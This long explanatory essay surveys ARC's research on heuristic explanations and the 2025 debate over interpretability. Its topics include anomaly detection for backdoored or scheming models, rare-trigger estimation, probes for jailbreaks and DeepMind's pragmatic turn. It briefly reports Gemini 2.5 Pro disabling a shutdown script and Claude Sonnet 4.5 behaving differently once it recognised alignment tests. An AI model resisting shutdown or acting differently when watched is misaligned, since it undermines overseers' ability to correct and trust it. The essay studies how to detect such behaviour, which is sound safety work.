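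Before it turned to circuits, ARC considered a simpler problem, counting triangles in random graphs. A similar principle held there, but the problem was too simple for the result to be interesting. Eric Neyman of ARC reports that when the team generated small reversible circuits with the property, they could immediately see why the circuits had it. This fits the conjecture, but little in such small circuits could go unnoticed.

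*Amplifying the Computational No-Coincidence Conjecture* proves that, given one further assumption, the conjecture implies a much stronger version of itself. Among circuits without the surprising property, the share for which no hint works can be made as close to 100% as desired, although the time needed to check the hints may grow very quickly. The post's author is inclined to think the conjecture is false, partly because the stronger version is harder to believe. But a disproof should be very hard to find, because it would also prove that P ≠ NP, a famous open problem in computer science.

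### What the explanations are for

ARC had two main uses in mind. The first, mechanistic anomaly detection, means flagging an output that looks normal but was produced by a different mechanism than usual. ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* illustrates it with a diamond in a vault and an AI model that predicts what the security cameras will show. In the training data, the diamond appears on camera because it is really there. The explanation for the model's predictions would be that the picture stays the same because light keeps bouncing off the same object.

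Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a perfect fake between two frames of video. The model correctly predicts that the picture will not change, so its output looks normal. But the usual explanation no longer accounts for the prediction, because the object did change. A detector that checks whether the usual explanation still applies could flag the swap even if nobody had anticipated the trick.

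The same check might catch a model that gives honest answers in training only because honesty helps it survive, then starts to lie once it is in use. ARC proposed testing the idea on networks with backdoors, which are trained to behave differently when an input contains a secret trigger. The detector has to recognise inputs with the trigger after studying only clean ones. The method requires an explanation of the network's normal behaviour, and ARC conceded from the start that there was a good chance nobody could find one. ARC's later overview, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, lists mechanistic anomaly detection as an optional part of the programme.

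Low probability estimation means estimating how often a model produces an output too rare to turn up in sampling. Suppose a model behaves well until it sees evidence that it is no longer being tested, such as a news story from after its training, and its developers don't know what evidence would make it misbehave. They could define a distribution of random inputs broad enough to give at least a tiny probability to anything the model might see in use, then estimate how often the model would do something catastrophic on inputs from that distribution. They would need to define "catastrophic" so strictly that the model could not do it by accident.

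Developers could then train the model to lower the estimate, perhaps without ever finding the input that triggers the behavior. Finding that input may be practically impossible. For example, the cryptographic hash function SHA-256 turns any input into a string of 256 bits that looks random. Finding an input that gives one particular string is infeasible, but we can easily estimate that a random input does so with probability 1 in 2²⁵⁶.

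### A first test on small language models

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested several ways to estimate how often a network would choose a given token (a word or piece of a word) as the most likely to come next. The tests used three small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, including English words, fragments of Python code and strings of hexadecimal digits.

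To find the true probabilities, Wu and Hilton ran each network on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, usually 256 for each kind of input. Each estimation method could run the network only about 65,000 times, so plain sampling would almost always have returned zero. In its place, they used the best single guess for all the tokens.

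Two of the methods use importance sampling, which draws inputs from a distribution that makes the rare output more common, then weights the results to correct for this. If a phrase normally appears in one input in a million but appears in half the inputs from the new distribution, each hit gets a weight of 1/500,000. One method adjusts each position in the input separately. The other takes a random walk through possible inputs and can also find combinations of tokens that jointly produce the output.

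The method closest to ARC's programme is quadratic logit decomposition (QLD). It records the network's activations just before the final step and splits each record into two parts. One part measures how far the activations point in a direction that favours the target token, and the other contains everything else. The two parts are uncorrelated, and QLD assumes they are also independent, so it can combine the first part of any record with the second part of any other. This turns 65,000 records into 4.3 billion artificial ones. QLD estimates the token's probability as the share of artificial records that would produce it. A simpler method fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score.

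The table gives the average error for each network, measured as p/q − ln(p/q) − 1, where p is the true probability and q is the estimate. A perfect estimate scores 0, one ten times too high scores 1.4, and one ten times too low scores 6.7.

| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single guess (plain sampling) | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| QLD | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
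| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

QLD beat plain sampling but lost to both kinds of importance sampling. It also helped less in larger networks, cutting the error of the best single guess by 32% in the one-layer network but only 18% in the four-layer one, while the random walk's reduction rose from 38% to 44%. When Wu and Hilton gave QLD many more samples, it improved for a while and then levelled off, still behind importance sampling. They concluded that the presumption of independence caused the shortfall, because the two parts of the activations were related.

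This is a weak test of heuristic explanations in general, because QLD covers only the end of the network and doesn't explain how the earlier layers produce the activations. The task was also far from a real safety problem. The inputs were strings of independently drawn tokens, and the rare event was a single token, which a developer could block. Wu and Hilton remained interested in methods like QLD because importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour. Training a model on those inputs is ordinary adversarial training, which doesn't help if the trigger can't be found.

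The ranking also depends on the error measure. Wu and Hilton's measure is infinite when an estimate is zero, as it often was for several methods. They therefore first adjusted each method's estimates with a curve fitted to the true probabilities, which would be unknown in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison on the same networks with a measure that can handle zeros. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often failed outright on the rarest tokens, while QLD tended to estimate too high.

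Parulekar and Liu also introduced a method that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. It repeatedly keeps the activations that come closest to producing the target token, generates variations on them and raises the threshold for the next stage. If one in ten passes at each of six stages, the estimate is one in a million. When the measure penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally, the new method beat all the others on the one-layer and four-layer networks and tied with QLD on the two-layer one. When it penalised underestimates much more heavily, QLD did better because it tended to overestimate. The new method also relies on an assumption about how the activations are distributed, and Parulekar and Liu traced some of its worst underestimates to cases where that assumption did not fit the extremes of the distribution.

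## 2025: a former insider's objections and the replies

David Matolcsi did theoretical research at ARC from October 2023 to January 2025 and left because he no longer believed the plan would work. He then wrote three posts about the obstacles he saw. ARC supported the writing and recommends the posts on its website to readers who want to understand the objections. Matolcsi warns that he may misstate parts of the plan because he never fully grasped the thinking of Paul Christiano and Mark Xu, who had the most complete picture of it.

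His broadest complaint is that ARC's results are far from what its plan requires. He compares ARC to a team trying to bridge the Atlantic. The empirical researchers were laying bricks in Liverpool by studying tiny networks, while the theorists were paving the road in New York by discussing how to use explanations that nobody knew how to write. He also argues that parts of the plan may be impossible.

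### Facts with no explanation

Matolcsi's first objection to ARC's planned search for explanations is that some of a model's behaviour has no explanation inside the model. GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because a man of that name became president, but its weights record only that one word follows the other. The search therefore has to take some facts, which ARC calls empirical regularities, as given.

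But the search can't leave too much unexplained. It is also a pattern in the data that the model behaves well whenever the prompt asks it to. If the search stops at that pattern, it will never reveal a schemer, meaning a model that behaves well only until it sees a good opportunity to misbehave.

ARC planned to limit the search with a compute budget, set as a percentage of training compute, rather than draw a fixed line between the two kinds of fact. A score would steer the search towards the behaviour that most needed explaining. Matolcsi argues that any natural score would steer it wrongly. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but has no theory connecting them. By most standards, an explanation that derives both facts from gravity is better than one that lists them separately, so the search would be rewarded for working out a theory the model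 doesn't have. It could keep doing this until its budget ran out, without reaching anything to do with deception. To avoid this, the score would have to reward only explanations that the model itself "knows", and Matolcsi is not sure that this idea makes sense. He couldn't see how to apply it to the small networks ARC was then studying, which find the position of the second-largest number in a list.

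This is harder for models that act in the world. We can usually explain why a shop has food on its shelves by saying that competent people are employed to stock them. An explanation of an AI system's success will probably need similar shortcuts. But the explanation "a competent system is trying to make the cameras show a diamond" fits both a system that guards the diamond and one that fakes the camera image.

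Matolcsi also doubts the no-coincidence principle in mathematics itself. The Hadamard conjecture is that for every multiple of four there is a square grid of that size, filled with +1s and −1s, in which any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Mathematicians overwhelmingly expected it to be true, but ARC could not find a simple reason why it should be. ARC was therefore more or less committed to believing that either the conjecture is false or everyone has missed a simple explanation.

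Xu replied that ordinary training already solves the budget problem. Nobody specifies which facts a network should memorise and which it should derive from something more general, yet by reducing its error, training leads it to memorise "Obama" and compress facts about falling fruit. Xu argued that a well-chosen score for explanations could similarly favour those that assume only what the model has memorised. Such explanations would have to account for deception rather than assume it, because a model that deceives does so for a reason.

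Matolcsi was not persuaded by Xu's analogy. He argues that training favours simple models that fit the data, which explains why networks learn useful things but doesn't rule out scheming. The search for explanations has to uncover scheming reliably even though, in his view, scheming is irrelevant to the model's performance. The claim of irrelevance seems too strong, because if a schemer behaves well in training to bide its time, that reasoning produces the good performance and a full explanation has to include it. But the search could still stop at a shallower explanation, and Xu's analogy gives no reason why it wouldn't.

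Christiano answered in 2026, after returning to ARC, and by then the plan had changed. In 2025, ARC had expected to treat some facts about computations as brute facts, such as a chess program's rule that a queen is worth nine pawns. Christiano now found that worrying, because "the model tells the truth" could also be treated as a brute fact. ARC now holds that everything inside a computation has an explanation, and that only facts about the outside data may be taken as given. On this view, it should be possible to work out from a chess model's weights how much less often it wins without its queen, more accurately than by playing out games.

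Under the new plan, ARC also wants a single explanation of the whole model that helps answer any typical question about it, instead of budgeting effort between questions. The explanation would have roughly as many parameters as the model. The search for it should prefer simple facts about the data. "Obama follows Barack" takes up a tiny part of the weights, whereas "this model always behaves well" is about as complicated as the model itself, so no sensible learning method would adopt it as a basic fact.

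This is a better answer than ARC had in 2025, and its failure would be visible, because ARC can no longer blame brute facts about the world if it can't explain a network that only plays chess. Christiano concedes that the change makes the programme look far more ambitious. Nobody has yet shown that such an explanation can be found for a large trained network. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, published by ARC in 2026, says that the team does not fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding structure and using it to correct an estimate. It also describes real-world data as a set of well-defined questions that ARC has barely started on.

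### Harmless novelty and familiar bad reasons

Matolcsi's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025) argues that a detector based only on clean examples will also flag harmless behaviour that those examples don't cover. Suppose a robber attacks a diamond vault with a swarm of nanobots, and the AI system guarding it builds its own swarm and shoots them down. The diamond is safe, but the detector flags the AI's behaviour because the diamond isn't safe for the usual reason. Matolcsi suspected that even a robber with an unfamiliar type of drill would cause a false alarm, while his colleagues expected false alarms only in more outlandish cases. He wasn't sure that this was a real disagreement, because nobody had a specific algorithm to discuss.

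Even rare false alarms could make the detector useless. If one input in 1,000 is new but harmless and one in a billion leads to a betrayal, a detector that flags everything new will raise a million false alarms for each real one.

The detector could also miss the betrayal. A schemer behaves well in training because doing so helps it gain power later, and it turns on its developers for the same reason. If "the usual reason" is broad enough to cover nanobots, it may well cover the betrayal too. The supposedly clean examples might also include small harms by the schemer that nobody noticed.

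ARC often worked on an easier version of the problem, in which developers have a slow model they trust and train a faster one to give the same answers. An anomaly can then be defined as any case where the fast model gives a different answer from the one the slow model would give. But the detector has to run as quickly as the fast model, so it can't run the slow one and compare. ARC's rough idea was to find parts of the two models that play the same role. Matolcsi's counterexample is a strong chess network and a program that searches every possible continuation of the game. They often choose the same move, but he can't imagine which activations in the network would correspond to which steps of the exhaustive search.

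For the general problem, ARC had a proposal based on the fact that half-finished tampering tends to leave inconsistent evidence. Suppose two cameras watch the diamond and we delete half of the AI system's planned actions. If the system was guarding the vault, the diamond may now be stolen, but both cameras will show the same thing. If it was tampering with the cameras, one may show the diamond and the other an empty vault. If a prediction model forecasts such a contradiction for any subset of the actions, that would reveal the tampering.

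Matolcsi thought this was clever but doubted that it would work in general. Checking every subset of 40 actions would take more than a trillion predictions, although he expected a smarter search to avoid this. A system that hires people to tamper with the cameras is harder to catch, because hiring is a single action and deleting it cannot leave the tampering half done. ARC might instead delete parts of the explanation, such as "the hired people will tamper with the second camera". But an honest explanation also contains parts like "gravity is constant", and Matolcsi had no idea what a prediction without gravity would look like. The method can also wrongly flag an honest system. If a robber tries to tamper with both cameras and the AI system defends them, deleting half of the system's actions leaves one camera undefended and produces the same contradiction. ARC acknowledged this last problem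 but had no solution.

Jacob Hilton, who was leading ARC's research, replied that false alarms were among the objections that worried him most, but that Christiano still thought ARC could overcome them. Outside ARC, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested detectors that use a model's internal features and found that they detected anomalies well on some tasks. But these detectors look for inputs that differ substantially from the training environment, and harmless new inputs can also differ in this way, so the result doesn't settle Matolcsi's objection. ARC has put the problem aside. According to *A Mike's-Eye View*, nobody has managed to state the idea as a precise mathematical conjecture.

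### Triggers too rare to register

The third post, *Low Probability Estimation* (2025), questions whether ARC could estimate rare catastrophic risks well enough to train them away. Matolcsi borrows an example from Christiano, in which a schemer could behave perfectly until somebody shows it the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number. The factors are easy to check by multiplying, but finding them is far beyond present computers, so nobody will be able to show them to the schemer until people have much more computing power.

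The developers who define the random inputs for ARC's estimate don't know the primes either, so they can only include random numbers of the right length. Each prime has 1,024 binary digits, and a random string of that length has about a 1 in 10³⁰⁸ chance of being one of them. If the estimated risk from everything else is one in a billion, even a tiny error in that figure will be far larger than the trigger's contribution. Training the model to lower the total will therefore not affect the trigger.

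Many triggers are easier to include in a model's inputs. *Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk with the same title as Matolcsi's post, used the example of a model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. Developers can put future dates into the inputs without knowing which one matters. The RSA objection applies to a model whose trigger nobody can guess. ARC has to deal with such models because it wants a method that works in the worst case, and Hilton listed the problem among his main worries. ARC thought it would need more sophisticated estimates or anomaly detection, which doesn't depend on how rare the trigger is. Either option only moves the difficulty to a method that nobody knows how to build.

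Matolcsi also asks whose probability ARC is trying to estimate. Suppose a model turns dangerous when a prompt is extremely untrue, extremely unnecessary and extremely unkind, and each property appears in 2 of 10,000 sampled prompts. If the three are independent, the chance of meeting all of them at once is

(2/10,000)³ = 8 × 10⁻¹², or one in 125 billion.

If they always occur together, it is one in 5,000, which is 25 million times higher. The right answer depends on how people write, so studying the model's weights can't settle it.

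ARC replied that its estimates only have to be as good as the information in the model's weights. The explanation should capture a link between unkindness and untruth if the weights encode one, but it doesn't have to do better than the model. Matolcsi found this reasonable for defending against scheming models but not very useful for predicting ordinary misbehaviour, because there is no particular reason for the weights to encode how often something will trigger it.

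He also couldn't say exactly what "knowledge" meant here. It might mean probabilities that training has somehow built into the weights, an idea he still couldn't explain after a year at ARC. Or it might mean the schemer's own forecast of when its trigger will appear. Extracting that forecast would be very useful, but this is the old problem of getting a model to reveal what it knows, and estimating probabilities over a distribution of inputs doesn't obviously help.

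His biggest doubt was whether such estimates could work at all. He imagined giving ChatGPT ten random English words and estimating the probability that it would write at least 100 words ending in a death threat. There are so many unlikely routes to that ending that he saw no way to add up their probabilities. He counted Wu and Hilton's experiments, in which importance sampling beat the method inspired by ARC's ideas, as a negative result. He was also negative about a mathematical result in a toy setting, and said he could be because he had probably done most of the work on it.

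ARC later gave a clearer answer to the question of whose probability it is. Developers would use samples to learn how people write, and would closely analyze only the model's mechanisms. The problem of the unguessable trigger remains unsolved.

### Would a working framework be enough?

Hilton thought the best argument for ARC's work was an intermediate goal rather than the full plan. That goal was a formal framework for heuristic explanations good enough to apply convincingly to neural networks. He thought such a framework would quite likely be useful for something, for the same reason that a complete mechanistic understanding of a network would be. Anomaly detection and rare-event estimation would then be test cases that ARC could replace if they failed.

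Matolcsi agreed that such a framework would be exciting but asked for a use that didn't run into brute facts about the world. Hilton discussed this with colleagues and found only one, estimating the rate of a formally defined catastrophe on formally defined inputs. He didn't find it compelling, partly because any model dangerous enough to matter will have learned from real data. Having a second network generate the inputs doesn't help much, since that network must also learn from real data. Hilton conceded that ARC could not avoid the problem, though he still thought it would be easier to tackle once there were explanations to work with. So the fallback is less independent of the full plan than it first appears, because both need an answer to Matolcsi's first objection before they can help with frontier models.

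Dmitry Vaintrob, who came to the field from mathematics, had earlier questioned the framework itself in a comment under Hilton's overview of ARC's research. He thought ARC's work on independence was useful but saw no evidence that a theory of it should be the foundation for explaining neural networks. He compared ARC's approach to Stephen Wolfram's attempt to derive all of physics from cellular automata (grids whose cells change according to fixed rules), which can be interesting without being the basis of physics. Vaintrob wanted ARC to test its assumptions on actual networks, for example by working out which things to treat as independent when an image model recognises the texture of a cat's fur. He asked for a less ambitious and more collaborative programme that would improve the statistical assumptions other interpretability researchers use.

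Hilton called this probably the best critique of ARC's agenda he had read since work on heuristic explanations began, and said his reply did not fully rebut it. He was comfortable defending the search for a mathematical notion of explanation, but thought ARC had spent too much effort on one very specific version of it. He also noted that mechanistic interpretability had rarely beaten simpler methods on practical tasks. Vaintrob answered that by this standard Darwin would have earned no credit until somebody used his ideas to breed better crops. He preferred to judge a field by whether it had correctly predicted how networks work inside. ARC had few results by either standard at the time.

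### The odds in 2025

Matolcsi understood that people at ARC usually gave the ambitious plan a 10–20% chance of success, but he put it at about 0%. He admitted that this might sound overconfident, but said that with so much at stake, any higher number would have obliged him to keep working there. His reasoning is grounds for distrusting arguments from small probabilities, but it doesn't show that the true figure is closer to 0% than 2%. Christiano gave his own 2026 estimate as about 10% in *Returning to ARC*.

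If a failed attempt produced nothing useful, odds of 10–20% would justify the bet only if success were worth at least five to ten times what the same people could otherwise achieve. At 0%, only by-products could justify it. Matolcsi thought there was a decent chance of finding some, such as a neat technique that works in practice without solving the whole problem. But he thought that working on a very unlikely plan was a poor way to look for them, and that his former colleagues would agree if they shared his estimate of the odds.

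He said he would be extremely impressed if ARC found one method that could explain several small networks doing different algorithmic tasks, and he would start to hope that the method could extend to models trained on real data. Success on a single task, such as finding the second-largest number, would also impress him, but he would want to study the details before changing his view much.

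## 2025: leading interpretability researchers lower their aims

While Matolcsi was writing up his doubts about ARC, the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind was losing confidence in a different approach to fully understanding models. Its leader, Neel Nanda, had once hoped that researchers could reverse-engineer whole models. The team spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, then the field's biggest bet for breaking a language model into parts that people can understand. In March 2025 it reported that sparse autoencoders had performed worse than a much simpler method on a practical task.

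### Sparse autoencoders against a simple baseline

A language model seems to represent many more concepts than it has neurons, so one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that tries to separate them. It takes the model's activations x at one layer and rebuilds them as a sum of directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ.

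Each d is a fixed direction, and each f, called a latent, gives the strength of that direction for the current input. Training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ × (number of latents above zero),

where x̂ is the rebuilt version and λ sets the penalty for using extra latents. Some of the team's dictionaries had about 131,000 latents, of which only a small share are on at once. The hope is that each latent stands for one concept. The difference x − x̂ is the part of the activations that the dictionary leaves unexplained.

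Because nobody has a list of a model's true concepts to compare a dictionary with, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested whether the dictionaries were useful. They used probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to try to detect when a user of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model with nine billion parameters, meant harm. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, extra text meant to make the model comply. Some harmless requests looked harmful, such as a request to count the words in a dangerous question. The researchers trained the probes on 4,046 prompts with four kinds of jailbreak. The hardest test used 3,850 prompts from other datasets, with jailbreaks and harmful-looking but harmless requests that did not appear in the training data.

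The baseline was a linear probe, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results. The other probes could use only a few latents. Smith and colleagues expected these to work better on new jailbreaks, because a probe built from a few meaningful concepts should be less able to pick up accidental patterns.

The linear probe instead generalised better than the probes built on autoencoder latents. The score was the chance that a probe would rank a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and 0.999 on the new ones. The best single latent could not properly separate even the training prompts. Probes with about 20 latents could, but did distinctly worse than the linear probe on the new jailbreaks. Further training of the autoencoders on chat data closed only about half the gap.

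The team also trained linear probes on the rebuilt activations x̂ instead of the originals. The table shows how much this lowered the score.

| Dictionary | Training prompts | Similar test prompts | New datasets and jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.0009 | 0.0018 | 0.048 |
| With further training on chats | 0.0013 | 0.0024 | 0.039 |

The dictionaries lost information about harmful intent, and the loss was 16 to 27 times larger on unfamiliar prompts than on familiar ones.

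The comparison was slightly unfair to the autoencoders. The team had noticed from the autoencoders' latents that only the harmless training prompts contained questions, and it removed this clue before comparing the probes. Otherwise, the linear probe might have learned to look for question marks. The autoencoders may have done worse because their dictionaries are poor, or because the model has no single concept of harmful intent for them to find.

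Smith and colleagues would not have changed course over this result alone, but other researchers were finding much the same. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that simple methods matched autoencoders even at spotting flaws in datasets, where autoencoders had looked promising. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, they write that one encouraging result after another disappeared once they found a strong baseline. The DeepMind team stopped giving priority to basic research on sparse autoencoders, but kept them as a tool for exploring puzzling behaviour.

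### Nanda's doubts about guarantees

In April 2025 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an essay calling for more research into the inner workings of models. A common argument for such research is that a deceptive model can output whatever its developers want to hear, but its internal computations would be much harder to fake. Nanda had once believed that this made interpretability a path to highly reliable safeguards, meaning something like a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophe. In May he explained why he had changed his mind.

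Leading researchers lowered their aims partly because every available tool misses part of the computation. A sparse autoencoder leaves an error term, and researchers can misread the latents it finds. Nanda thinks networks combine some clean structure with a long tail of messy, half-learned rules. He guesses that deception belongs to the clean part, but he can't be sure.

Researchers also have no ground truth to check an explanation against, so they rely on indirect measures and can easily fool themselves. Nanda gave an example in an interview with Robert Wiblin, recorded in July 2025 for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. In a well-known experiment, David Bau's research group edited a language model so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. When asked how to get to the tower, the model gave train directions to Rome, which suggested that the researchers had changed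 the stored fact. But a prompt that mentioned the tower and then asked where Barack Obama was born could also get the answer "Rome". The edit had apparently added a very strong new record without removing the old one.

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) works around the missing ground truth by using artificial data with known features. Three of the four leading autoencoder designs found only 7–9% of the true features, although they accounted for about 71% of the variation in the data. An autoencoder can therefore reconstruct data well using features that are mostly wrong.

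Nanda also argued that nobody can show that deception is absent. Finding a mechanism for deception would be evidence of a problem, but failing to find one is little evidence that none exists. He asked whether researchers would have to understand 90%, 99% or 99.99% of a model before they could rule out deception. One reader suggested that if they understood 99.9%, they could run that part and discard the rest. Nanda answered that the part they kept might still carry hidden information in the exact strengths of its latents, and that many rules that make sense individually might combine into something unexpected. A very capable model might also learn to arrange its computations so that interpretability tools can't read them.

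None of this makes interpretability worse than other methods. Nanda objected to what he called an isolated demand for rigour, in which people dismissed behavioural tests because a clever model could pass them dishonestly, but then relied on interpretability, which had equally serious gaps. He thought that without a breakthrough, neither would be highly reliable for systems much smarter than people. He was less certain what large numbers of AI researchers might achieve.

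He still recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several. A probe that takes little compute could check everything a model does and trigger a slower, more accurate test when it flags something. Researchers could change a model's activations so that it no longer detected that it was being tested, which would make behavioural tests more informative. They could also use interpretability to investigate strange behaviour, then confirm their suspicions by other means. Even an inaccurate tool helps if it makes different mistakes from the other layers. For early powerful systems, though, he would probably start by monitoring the reasoning that models write out.

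In the interview with Wiblin, he described shifting from a low chance of an "incredibly big deal" to a high chance of a "medium big deal". He thought the most ambitious version of the field was probably dead because the obstacles were too great to overcome before companies deployed human-level systems.

### Complexity and the track record

Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott went further in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025), an article for the online magazine AI Frontiers. They compare AI models to the weather, which nobody predicts by following each molecule. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and had been sceptical of the field for years.

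Their main argument is that the weights of an advanced model take up terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind might take up less than a kilobyte. If such a short explanation were possible, the model could probably have been far smaller. A summary also loses the edge cases, where many of the risks are.

Hendrycks and Hiscott also list disappointing results. One method for highlighting the important parts of an image gave nearly the same pictures when researchers replaced layers of the network with random numbers. A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to have a clear meaning until researchers tried a different dataset. DeepMind researchers spent months tracing one skill in the 70-billion-parameter model Chinchilla, and their account became less accurate when the format of the task changed slightly. Hendrycks and Hiscott prefer to work with patterns across many neurons,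 which researchers can find and adjust without tracing circuits.

Their claim that the field has produced roughly no returns is too strong. Christopher Potts of Stanford lists counterexamples in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025). One is the discovery of induction heads, which continue a pattern from earlier in a text, and which led to better designs for a rival to the transformer. But these successes improved performance without giving any assurance about behaviour on untested inputs.

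### The pragmatic turn

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, published on 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team formally gave up complete reverse-engineering as its goal. It cited slow progress, the difficulty of applying existing tools to models that reason at length and use other software, and the persistent errors of sparse autoencoders. Larger autoencoders had found new concepts in what smaller ones left as error.

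The team now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI and looks for a proxy task, a measurable version of the problem that it can try on today's models. In one such task, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and colleagues who don't know the goal try to find it. In others, they predict which small change to a prompt will stop an unwanted behaviour. The team still welcomes exploratory projects but aims for signs of progress within two weeks. It also tries simple methods first. For example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would shut it down. The team read the model's written reasoning and found confusion about which instruction took priority. Once the prompt specified the priority, the model always complied.

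Its leading example comes from Anthropic, whose model Claude Sonnet 4.5 unexpectedly scored 0% for misbehaviour on the company's existing alignment tests because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. They found the direction by comparing a single pair of prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not find a better one. Google DeepMind acknowledges that the subtraction itself could have caused some of the misbehaviour, but doubts that it did.

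The same example shows how much the team now expects from partial understanding, since the intervention repaired a test that had stopped working even though nobody could fully explain Sonnet 4.5. The team still considers full reverse-engineering a legitimate bet that might work with time and investment. It wants people to judge that bet by results on tasks, like any other method, and thinks most additional researchers would do more good on pragmatic projects.

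### Replies from the ambitious side

Some critics thought this way of choosing projects would rule out important discoveries. A commenter on the announcement pointed out that Newton could hardly have explained in advance what mechanics would be useful for. At a workshop the following week, Bau (2025), in *In Defense of Curiosity*, compared the field to Venetian glassmaking in the 17th century. The DeepMind team concedes that undirected research may produce the biggest breakthroughs and that its members disagree about how much of it to do. It expects researchers to do plenty of it anyway, because they enjoy it.

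Proxy tasks can also mislead. Another commenter noted that researchers can get secrets out of some current models by writing the start of the model's answer, which may stop working on models that detect this. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* (2026) argues that interpretability has to compete with methods that need fewer resources and don't try to explain anything, so work survives if it scores well, whether or not it produces understanding.

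Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, made the fullest case for ambition in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), posted four days after DeepMind's announcement. He compares testing a model from outside to debugging software by printing a few values at a time, whereas a proper debugger exposes wrong assumptions the programmer didn't know they had made. He also argues that a safety method is more likely to keep working on very different future systems if its developers know why it works.

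Gao denies that ambitious work lacks feedback. Researchers can switch off everything outside a proposed circuit and see whether the model still performs. Every existing method scores exactly zero on their strictest tests, so there is plenty of room to measure improvement. In 2022, the best account of how a small model works out who receives something in a sentence used more than two dozen attention heads, with 64 channels each. Gao's team now explains behaviours of similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons, though in networks specially trained to have few connections. Gao doesn't expect this technique to scale to frontier models by itself. His next target is an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's language model from 2018.

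In the sharpest reply to Gao's post, a commenter argued that no person can hold all the detail of a large model in mind. Reliably answering even one question about it would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere changes the answer. The commenter had once hoped heuristic arguments would help, but became less optimistic because of self-repair, in which other parts of a network compensate when researchers switch one part off. Another commenter defended Gao, arguing that training a model to satisfy a partial interpretability tool encourages problems that the tool can't detect. A full explanation might hold up better under such training, because developers could use it to find and correct the cause of a problem.

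### Which objections reach proof-grade work

Most of these arguments concern explanations that people read. ARC wants explanations that only an algorithm has to read, and a computer checks a compact proof, so neither has to fit in a kilobyte. Hendrycks and Hiscott are right that a short summary would lose the edge cases, but this doesn't rule out a long explanation that keeps them. Somebody still has to find that explanation, and people can't work out the mechanisms in terabytes of weights by hand, as they did for the 2024 proofs.

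Labelling concepts also mostly stops being a problem. Verification doesn't depend on whether a latent means "harmful intent", and a dictionary that mixes up human concepts could still give a tight bound. Researchers would still need to define the harmful behaviour formally. DeepMind's linear probe is mildly encouraging because it is a simple formula that tracks a vague human idea very well. But its score of 0.999 on 3,850 prompts falls far short of establishing a definition that holds on every input.

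Unexplained error is a more serious problem, and it weakens proofs more than estimates. Suppose an explanation accounts for 71% of the variance in a layer, like the autoencoders in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. The typical size of the error is then √0.29, or 54%, of the typical variation in the activations. If the layer has 3,600 activations and the error points in a random direction, only about 1/60 of its length falls along the one direction that matters for the output. A worst-case proof has to allow for all of the error falling along that direction, so its bound is about 60 times looser before the error reaches the next layer.

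DeepMind's results suggest that the error in its dictionaries is not random. The error contained information about harmful intent, and losing that information did the most damage on unfamiliar jailbreaks. An estimate that treated this error as noise might look accurate on ordinary prompts and fail on the unusual ones that matter most for safety. ARC's answer is to keep looking until no structure is left in the error. Larger dictionaries kept finding new concepts there, so the search might take a long time, at least with this tool.

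Self-repair, in which a backup turns on when another part fails, causes a similar split between methods. It can make intervention tests misleading, because switching off an important part may change nothing. A proof avoids this problem because it calculates with the weights instead. But the presumption of independence leaves out the link between the failure and the backup. If the main part fails on 1% of inputs and the backup is on for the same 1%, treating them as independent gives a failure rate of 0.01 × 0.99, or about 1%, when the true rate is zero.

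Nanda's worry about ground truth applies to estimates of very rare events. Wu and Hilton could check their estimates by running the networks, but nobody can do that for a failure that happens once in a trillion inputs. Accurate estimates of more common events would be some evidence that a method works, but it might still be wrong about a failure caused by a hidden trigger. The worry does not apply to a valid compact proof, because its bound holds whether or not anyone can check it by experiment.

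A proved bound would also be the strongest way to show that deception is absent, if someone could define the deception and the inputs. A model that hid its computations could make the bound too loose to be useful, but couldn't make it false. An estimate could be misleadingly low, because the method might find no structure in a trigger that the model had disguised as random-looking weights.

The demand for results on tasks applies to both approaches. In 2024, importance sampling had already beaten the method inspired by ARC's ideas, much as the linear probe beat the sparse autoencoders. Compact proofs have done better on a different task, exposing faults in explanations that had passed intervention tests, but only in toy networks. Google DeepMind holds work on such networks to a higher standard because they may have quirks that frontier models don't share.

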